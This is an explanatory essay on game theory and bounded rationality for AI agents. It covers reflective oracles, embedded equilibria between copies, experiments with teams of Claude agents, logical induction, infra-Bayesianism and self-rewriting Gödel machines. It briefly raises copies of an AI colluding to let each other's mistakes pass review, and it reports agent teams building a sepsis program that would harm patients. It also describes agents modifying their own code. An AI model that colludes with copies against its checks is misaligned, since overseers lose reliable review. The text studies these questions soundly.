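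*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, discusses two results that seemed to rule out a general solution. John Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.
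- The class contains simple variants of its policies, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every policy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some fixed probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. A rational player of matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If the payoffs change by small random amounts, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the players don't randomize. Then either they fail to predict each other, or a player misses the chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

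### An oracle that can answer at random

More than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the reflective oracle, which led to a solution. The oracle answers questions about whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, produces a given output on a given input with a probability above some number. It answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. When a program may run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.

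The oracle avoids contradictions by randomizing some of its answers. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output A, then output A only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output A, and if it always answered no, the program would always output A, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs A with probability $1-r$. The oracle may randomize only if this probability is exactly 1/2, so $r$ must be 1/2.

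Matching pennies has the same structure. Let $p$ be the probability that the matcher plays heads and $q$ the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's expected payoff is $q$ for heads and $1-q$ for tails, so the matcher asks whether $q$ is above 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher asks whether $p$ is above 1/2 and plays tails if so.

1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, which would make $q$ equal to 0.
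2. If $q$ were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails. The mismatcher would then always play heads, which would make $q$ equal to 1.
3. So $q$ is exactly 1/2. If $p$ were anything other than 1/2, the mismatcher would get a definite answer and $q$ would be 0 or 1, so $p$ is 1/2 as well.

The only consistent result is that both players randomize evenly and win half the rounds on average. Each player follows a fixed rule, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

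An agent can use the same method to choose between any two actions $a$ and $b$. It asks about a program that outputs $a$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl[V(a)-V(b)+1\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the value of each action. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when $a$ is worth more than $b$. For the matcher, comparing heads with tails, it equals $q$.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a program can carry out using one particular reflective oracle. The class contains every computable policy, a mixture that gives some weight to every policy in the class, and a best reply to that mixture. A Bayesian player can therefore be uncertain which of these policies its opponent follows, while its own policy is among those that an equally uncertain opponent considers. The same method gives a class of environments. An AIXI that uses these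 environments as its hypotheses is often called reflective AIXI, and the theorems still apply when it meets another reflective AIXI.

Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the class because the class lacks the last property on the list. It includes a randomizing policy that no deterministic policy in the class can imitate at every step. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the oracle influences the exact values of the actions, through the probability it assigns to programs that never produce an output, and so can create the ties between them that make randomizing rational.

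In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care about little beyond the next round, they end up randomizing almost evenly. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, so it has no reason of its own to randomize.

If the players don't know the game, they may never try the actions that would correct their beliefs, as happened to AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The convergence theorem therefore assumes players who use Thompson sampling, which explores more than a Bayesian player would. In any computable game, the probability that each of these players is within a chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1 over time. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

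The theorem doesn't show that learning the game is safe, because a player that has permanently ruined its prospects still counts as playing a best reply. Other theorems about asymptotic optimality have the same limitation.

### From the limit to a real machine

The theorem's policies, like those that come close to AIXI's expected value, are limit-computable, which means a program can approach them through provisional answers. There is no general way to tell when an answer is final, so a player with a deadline can't know whether to trust its current one. The convergence theorems also don't give the number of rounds the players need.

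The assumption that all players use the same oracle is a separate difficulty, because sharing an oracle already partly coordinates them. Suppose two players both win if they choose the same side of a coin. One consistent oracle can lead both to play heads, and another can lead both to play tails. If one player consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they choose different sides, even though both oracles are consistent.

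Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to follow a Nash equilibrium without it. For example, in rock, paper, scissors, someone whose opponent usually plays rock might sensibly play paper instead of randomizing.

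### Playing against a copy

A player in a Nash equilibrium compares its actions while holding the other players' policies fixed. This assumption is questionable if another player is its copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. Its rewards are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
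| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, and defecting gives the agent 1 more whatever the copy does, so the agent should defect. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. If the agent cooperates, its copy does too and each gets 2, whereas each gets 1 if the agent defects, so the agent should cooperate.

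In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of agents that reason in the evidential way. Like joint AIXI, these agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's own choice can shift its beliefs about other agents. In one example, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Let $s$ be the probability that an agent gives to facing a copy, and $x$ the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. The expected rewards are

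$$\text{cooperate: } 2s+2x(1-s),\qquad \text{defect: } s+(1+2x)(1-s).$$

The difference is $2s-1$, so the agent cooperates once it considers a copy more likely than not.

Suppose $s$ starts at 0.2, so both agents defect. An unrelated opponent would defect in the first round with probability 0.5, in both of the first two with probability 0.3 and in all of the first three with probability 0.2. Every round in which the two agents act alike is evidence that they are copies, so $s$ rises to 0.33, then 0.45, then 0.56, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If unrelated opponents had a 30% chance of defecting forever, $s$ would never exceed 0.45, and the copies would defect forever.

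The result depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior favors copies, because a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. This makes a copy more likely than any particular alternative, but there are many alternatives. Whether a copy's prior probability is high enough for the result to hold still depends on the choice of universal machine.

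Meulemans and colleagues call the result of such reasoning an embedded equilibrium. Each player's policy is a best reply, given a shared assumption about how the others' policies would differ if its own did. If players assume the others' policies would stay the same, this is a Nash equilibrium. If they assume a copy's policy would change too, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. They prove that in repeated games with a grain of truth, their agents' play comes close to an embedded equilibrium if all the agents start with the same beliefs. To provide the grain of truth, they use either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about a universal predictor. With the new oracle, agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and must all use the same prior.

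### Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

Meulemans and colleagues consider causal reasoning correct for an agent that intervenes from outside the system it is modelling. But an embedded agent's decision is one of the events in its world. If the agent ignores the evidence its decision provides about similar agents, it predicts them less well. Such similarities may be common among AI systems, since many agents can run on the same trained model and separately built agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem.

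A defender of causal decision theory can accept all of this as an account of prediction. The agent may be certain that its copy will do the same as it does and still hold that this is no reason to cooperate, because cooperating doesn't make the copy cooperate. Evidential decision theorists answer that agents who follow the causal advice against their copies always end up with 1 when they could have had 2. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the agent should hold the copy's choice fixed when it imagines choosing differently. If the copy is exact and in the same situation, holding its choice fixed means imagining something that cannot happen.

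The mathematics of embedded equilibria doesn't settle this. Once both copies are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, and the agents' beliefs about what would follow from it are undefined. The theory defines these beliefs by giving defection a tiny probability and letting it shrink to zero. If that probability is assigned to both copies defecting together, defection is worth 1 and cooperation is the best reply, but if it is assigned to one agent defecting while the other cooperates, defection is worth 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The theory takes this assignment as an input. The agent that has to choose between five and ten dollars faces the same difficulty about actions it knows it won't take.

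Cooperation also does not prove that an agent reasons evidentially. A conventional agent can learn to cooperate with its copy if it believes that its environment copies its actions. This belief is false, since the opponent chooses independently in each round, but it leads to the same choices. Meulemans and colleagues consider the evidential agent's belief easier to justify, because a world with two identical agents is simpler.

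### What equilibrium leaves out

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A theorem that players converge to some equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any of them. It also doesn't cover the effects on people outside the game. If one copy of an AI system checks another copy's work, cooperation between them could mean that the checker lets mistakes pass.

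Beliefs that the players never test make the problem worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that when players have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some beliefs. As with a dogmatic prior, two robots could do nothing forever because each expects a disaster if it moves. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may also get stuck because it believes that moving would be a sign that it lives in a bad world. A grain of truth doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees accurate predictions only about what follows from the actions the agent actually takes.

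### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The theorems are about players that calculate perfectly and maximize their own rewards. Current AI agents are trained language models that use software tools, and developers mostly test them one at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe behavior by a single agent carries over to a team that runs on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

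In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so they had to decide which goal mattered more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results in one task were therefore a poor guide to how its teams would do in another.

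The sepsis teams seem to have failed mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Their members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis allowed for these three behaviors. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

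In that study, all agents had the same assignment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to the situation in game theory. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users, in four simulated settings with a shared resource. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams had more agents that never acted. In group bookings, the agent that completed the order had usually been sent the relevant request, but often hadn't received it in time to act on it.

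Simple changes closed some of these gaps. Telling Opus 5 teams at a simulated clinic to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised their success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings, Opus 5 honored the request in 46% of cases with no changes and in 73% with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better without direct messages, so more communication was not always better.

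Both studies show that good behavior by one agent doesn't ensure good behavior by a group. They provide less evidence about the grain of truth problem, because most of the traced failures had more ordinary causes, such as unread messages and unclear responsibility. Perfectly predicting the other agents might not have helped an agent that didn't consider the problem at hand part of its job.

Two other experiments come closer to the theory because they involve similar agents that need to act differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the AI agents did. The proposed explanation is that the agents were too similar and all reacted to the warning in the same way. People's habits varied more,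 though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of that variety.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a way to make agents differ. A group of nine agents could finish all eight jobs if at least six requested resource A and at least two requested resource B. When each agent saw a different random number, nine of the 24 groups running on one model finished all eight. The total number of requests for A hardly changed, but they were better distributed among the groups.

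An agent that recognizes its copy may still fail to coordinate with it. Suppose two copies earn a reward only if one goes left and the other goes right. If they follow the same fixed rule and have the same information, they always fail. If each independently picks a road at random with equal odds, they succeed half the time. If one sees a 0 and the other a 1, and their shared rule sends 0 left and 1 right, they always succeed. Similarity makes cooperation easier in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but here the copies need some difference between them to succeed reliably.

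### Missing theorems and experiments

The most useful theorem would drop the shared oracle and cover players that each make their own approximate predictions in limited time. It would show that small errors in those predictions cause only small losses. Meulemans and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the benefits of mutual prediction remain when the predictions are approximate. If small errors can destroy those benefits, the existing convergence results have little relevance to real machines.

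A theorem about which equilibrium the players reach would also help. It could take the same form as the example with two copies, where the prior probability of a copy determines whether the players defect permanently or eventually cooperate. A general result would need a condition that designers can check in a trained system, and a measure of the outcome that includes the people it affects.

Researchers could test whether similarity matters by pairing an AI agent with an exact copy, with a differently trained version of the same model, and with another developer's model. Each pair would play one game that rewards acting alike and one that rewards acting differently, without being told how to reason. If agents cooperate more with partners that are more similar to them, and more often fail to act differently from those partners when the game rewards it, the theory of embedded equilibria describes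 something real about them. If similarity makes no difference, the results on unread messages and unclear responsibility are a better guide to how groups of AI agents will behave.

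## Whether the theory can cover an agent smaller than its world

Reflective oracles let agents model one another accurately, but no physical machine contains such an oracle. A real agent has to compute with a small part of the world's matter, so all its hypotheses are simplifications and none is fully true. This also makes every calculation an event in the world, which takes time and gives off heat.

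### When every hypothesis is false

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider realizability unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact description of that world would have astronomically many states, and working out its implications would take far more computation than the agent has.

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses. Before each toss, it can take a sure reward of 0.6, or it can guess the result and receive 1 if correct. The coin is fair, so a guess is worth 0.5 and the agent should always take the sure reward. But the agent has only two hypotheses, with equal weights. One is that the coin lands heads three times out of four, and the other is that it lands tails three times out of four.

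Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, a lead of 10 for one side is common, and it makes the odds $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. The agent is then practically certain of a false hypothesis and values a guess at 0.75. Even a lead of 1 makes a guess seem worth 0.625, so the agent guesses whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ. Over 10,000 tosses it earns about 990 less than it would have by always taking the sure reward, and the shortfall keeps growing at nearly the same rate forever.

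The guarantee for prediction still holds, since the agent predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses, but both are bad guides to this choice. On-policy convergence fails because the agent keeps expecting 0.75 and receiving 0.5. It never stops guessing because it gives the fair coin a weight of zero. With a weight of only one in a million, it would typically have stopped within about 200 tosses.

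Adding the fair coin fixes this example, but an agent smaller than its world will always leave something out. Three theories are attempts to describe what such an agent should do instead.

### Prices for unproved statements

Even an agent that knew the program behind its world might not have time to run it. It would then be uncertain about the program's output, even though that output follows logically from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

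Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this requirement with a weaker one, which they state in terms of a market. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. Each day a slow deductive process proves more sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a program that turns the history of prices into orders. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit its prices. (Polynomial time means that the running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.)

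A logical inductor cannot keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. If it did, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most 5 dollars, and it would gain 50 cents every day from then on.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process some program computes a logical inductor, and that its prices can approach the truth long before proofs are found. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. The statement that its output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down but may take centuries to check. The price of the $n$-th such statement on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If it kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and start again.

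Logical induction does not assume realizability, because none of the traders needs a true model of mathematics. Each trader only has to find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, and the prices only have to be good enough that no fast trader can profit from such a pattern indefinitely.

It can also handle sentences about itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

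Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices in game theory. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program could put a price on the sentence "this program will cooperate" and adjust the price while it looks for a proof.

The theory has serious limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees give no useful estimate of how long convergence takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*, 2020) also finds no upper bound in the theory on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do. A logical inductor also relies on track records. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this with its own aim of estimating a quantity from arguments about it.

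Some compromise between computability and consistency seems unavoidable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic produce probabilities that no program can compute. In logical induction, a program computes each day's prices, but only their limit is fully consistent.

Finally, a logical inductor doesn't choose actions. An agent could maximize expected utility under the inductor's prices, but it would run into the five-and-ten problem. The agent needs to know what would follow from actions it won't take, and no trade ever settles that question.

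### Advice that the agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question by using only the rewards the agent actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each, it chooses an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$.

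A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

must not stay above zero by any fixed margin as $T$ grows. It must also have a good reason for rejecting advice. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation in some set $M$ of rounds. The record of the hypothesis in those tests,

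$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose one option in each round pays 0 or 1, according to a binary digit of π that the agent has no time to calculate. The other option pays a sure amount, 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. Its record never falls, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate must be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average and this hypothesis's record rises, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too.

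The agent's estimates therefore average at least (0.49 + 0.6)/2 = 0.545, and since it must not overestimate, it has to earn that much. Always taking the sure amount would earn only 0.5. With promises still closer to 0.5, the requirement rises to 0.55, and the agent can meet it only by taking the digit in nearly all odd rounds and the sure amount in nearly all even ones.

The same conditions also determine what an agent learns to do in a decision that an agent with unlimited logical knowledge cannot solve consistently. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew its own choice and always picked the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it picked, the other would be worth more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A almost always, because the advice "take A and expect 0.5"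 is always accurate and the agent judges B only by the rewards it received when it took B, which were always 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that exaggerates soon runs out of money, but small regular allowances let it bid again and be tested further.

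An agent of this kind is easy to specify in general, unlike Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, but it behaves well only in the long run. It also aims at the reward for the present decision and ignores later effects, which is dangerous for an agent that never stops testing. In the workshop where flipping a switch may burn out the motor, some hypothesis always recommends the switch and promises a reward of 1. An agent that earns 0.5 by working has to keep testing that recommendation forever, so it eventually loses its motor. It still counts as rational afterwards, because every reward is then 0 and no hypothesis can accurately promise more.

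### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, keeps the idea of a model but lets the model be incomplete. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The environment may pick any member of the set in each round, and may take the whole history into account when it does. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

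$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

where $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ is the reward.

Such a hypothesis can be true without describing everything. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but the people around it may react in ways that only a set of distributions can cover. In the coin example, the hypothesis "the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6" remains true even if somebody changes the coin every day within those limits. The agent can count on only 0.4 from a guess, so it takes the sure 0.6.

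Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that makes decisions in this way. In one test it had two levers, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. These probabilities could change freely within their ranges at every step. The worst-case probability is 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, so the agent pulls lever 2.

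A Bayesian agent must first put weights on the possibilities. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls lever 1, and if they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the better lever. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls lever 2 and loses at most 0.3 per pull, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian with equal weights on all possibilities would also pull lever 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. But given a third lever with a sure reward of 0.45, the infra-Bayesian agent would switch to it, while that Bayesian would stay with lever 2, which it values at 0.6.

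In another experiment, one lever gave a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds it also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no weights on "safe" and "risky". When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the right weights, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent. The misinformed Bayesian agent failed because its weights were wrong, not because it lacked a hypothesis, so we can infer little from this result about cases like the coin.

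An agent with a single broad hypothesis never learns to do better than that hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy therefore study agents with many hypotheses, some of them narrower. They define regret relative to the best value that a true hypothesis $M$ guarantees:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(M,T)=\max_{\theta}\left(T\cdot\max_a f^{M}(a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]\right).$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case reward of action $a$ under $M$, and $\theta$ ranges over all environments that stay within the sets that $M$ allows. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns about as much as the most favorable true one guarantees. If it is also true that lever 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6, and the agent has that hypothesis, the agent has to learn to earn about 0.6 per pull.

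For repeated episodes in an environment with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on the average loss per episode shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, and the earlier one to about a fifth.

This is the strongest of the three guarantees, since it covers a finite number of rounds and does not need an exact model. It still requires some hypothesis to be true in the weaker sense. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so the designer has to find true hypotheses that are narrow enough to be useful. The bound for episodes also relies on a fresh start after each episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether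 any fast algorithm achieves a similar bound, so they have not yet shown that such an agent could fit inside its world.

Kosoy's physicalist version of the theory addresses the agent's place in the world more directly. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the computations that run in it, including the agent's own program, so the agent no longer has to start from a privileged stream of percepts. A known drawback is that such an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, which is a strange restriction on what it can value.

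### Calculations that affect the world

The definitions of logical induction and bounded inductive rationality limit computing time, but using that time has no downside for the agent. A logical inductor even gets more of it every day. The definitions leave out the physical effects of computing, which matter in Soares's Heating Up game, where taking more than one prize requires a long calculation whose heat destroys all the prizes.

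Wyeth expects an approximation of AIXI to learn about the heat from experience, and adds that the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the approximation. A boundedly rational inductive agent that plays the game many times shows why the boundary matters. If "crack the box" is one of its options, it tries that option, receives nothing, and learns to take a single prize without needing any concept of heat. But the agent also has to run its hypotheses and compare their bids before it can choose. If those calculations alone produce too much heat, the prizes are gone whichever option it picks.

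Wyeth considers this case unfair to the agent, but it is less unfair to the agent's designer, because a program that takes one prize without deliberating would succeed. That simpler program would rank higher under Orseau and Ring's definition, in which the world runs the program. A theory that evaluates only the agent's choices can't rank it higher, because the harm comes from how the agent chooses.

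### Machines that rewrite their own programs

An agent might avoid wasteful calculations by replacing its program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine whose initial code has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, and they take into account the resources that computing uses. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that rewriting now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

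Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that starting it now is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. The machine keeps searching while it waits, so the value of waiting already includes every rewrite it might find later.

Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It finds a rewrite of its code that takes 100 steps, during which it earns nothing, but that ends the search and raises its earnings to 0.6 per step. The rewrite would bring in 900 × 0.6 = 540, compared with 500 if the code never changed. But if 50 more steps of searching would turn up a rewrite that also takes 100 steps and raises earnings to 0.9, waiting would bring in 50 × 0.5 + 850 × 0.9 = 790. The machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting, so it keeps searching.

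The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. If it never finds a suitable proof, it runs its initial program forever, and the optimality theorem still holds. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a problem because people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but engineers often adopt a change without a proof because it worked in tests.

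Another difficulty arises when the new program will also act on proofs. The machine might argue that its successor is trustworthy because the successor acts only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem blocks this argument, because a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Schmidhuber correctly points out that a valid proof about one rewrite covers all later rewrites that it affects, but this doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof for a successor whose reasoning it can't follow in advance. Logical inductors avoid this obstacle by giving up certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these inductors learn from experience to trust their axioms and their own future beliefs.

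Engineers have given up the proofs as well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of versions, which it evaluates on programming tests. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and another agent that edits its own code went from 17% to 53% on a different part. Russell and Subramanian's theorems are about optimizing an agent's program, which current agents already change for themselves. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't modify the procedure that selects versions and explores new ones.

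An agent that tests many changes to itself will eventually accept a bad one by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk over the agent's whole life. A designer who accepts a 5% risk in total could allow 2.5% for the first rewrite, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving the allowance each time. If the statistical tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays below 5%. The guarantee covers only the objective that the tests measure.

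### Buying and building computing power

An agent can also change its machine. Schmidhuber gives the example of a Gödel machine that runs for 100 years and spends the first 10 building faster hardware. If it earns nothing in those years and afterwards earns in proportion to its speed, hardware more than about 11% faster increases its lifetime earnings, since 90 × 1.11 is about 100. Theorems about the best program for a fixed machine don't cover this decision, because the agent is choosing the machine.

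How much the extra power helps depends on the method that uses it. AIXItl's computing time doubles with each additional bit of program length, so a machine a million times as fast could consider programs only 20 bits longer, which is two or three characters of text. AIXItl would gain little from building faster hardware unless those few bits allowed a much better program. An agent with a more efficient method might gain a great deal from the same hardware.

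Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers agents that revise everything about themselves, including the part that makes the revisions. If a program carries out all the revisions, every resulting decision procedure is one that a program could have computed from the start. So self-improvement doesn't turn a computable agent into AIXI, however fast the agent becomes. Lu doesn't present this as a ceiling on practical improvement. The result allows unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't distinguish an answer in a second from an answer in a thousand years, a difference that matters more for a real agent.

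One could build a larger model in which buying hardware is one of the agent's actions, and describe how the world responds. That leads back to Orseau and Ring's agent, which requires a description of the world that nobody can write down.

### Optimal only from outside the class

In all these proposals, as in AIXI, a rule that compares every strategy in a class usually needs more computing power than any strategy in the class. AIXI considers all computable environments and is itself incomputable. AIXItl considers programs that take $t$ steps per cycle and needs about $2^l$ times as many steps itself. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in their theory, an agent that takes account of all hypotheses computable within a certain time limit cannot itself run within that limit, except in trivial cases.

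Critics object that such a rule is optimal only when seen from outside the class of strategies it searches. A robot with only as much computing power as the strategies in the class can't follow the rule, and a machine powerful enough to follow it could also use strategies outside the class. To call that machine optimal, one would have to search a larger class, which raises the same problem. On this view, AIXI's theory can explain why AIXI is well designed, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular robot is.

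In a few cases, the rule does belong to its own class. Reflective AIXI does because of its oracle. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also describes predictors that are universal mixtures and members of the pool they combine. But any two of these mixtures disagree forever on some sequences, and neither they nor reflective AIXI can run on a computer. These cases show that an ideal agent can fall within its own theory, but they do not help a weaker agent.

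The size of the gap also matters, and for AIXItl it is enormous. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues exceeds the time limit of its hypotheses by a factor that has to grow forever but can grow as slowly as one likes. An engineer could accept a small factor. The more serious obstacle is that the guarantee holds only in the limit, so nobody knows how many rounds the agent needs before its advice is good.

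After trying to connect AIXI's theory to bounded rationality, Wyeth concluded that the theory can't address it directly. He imagined an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, which would do the work. He gave up the idea because an agent with AIXI's power leaves the weaker reasoner nothing interesting to do.

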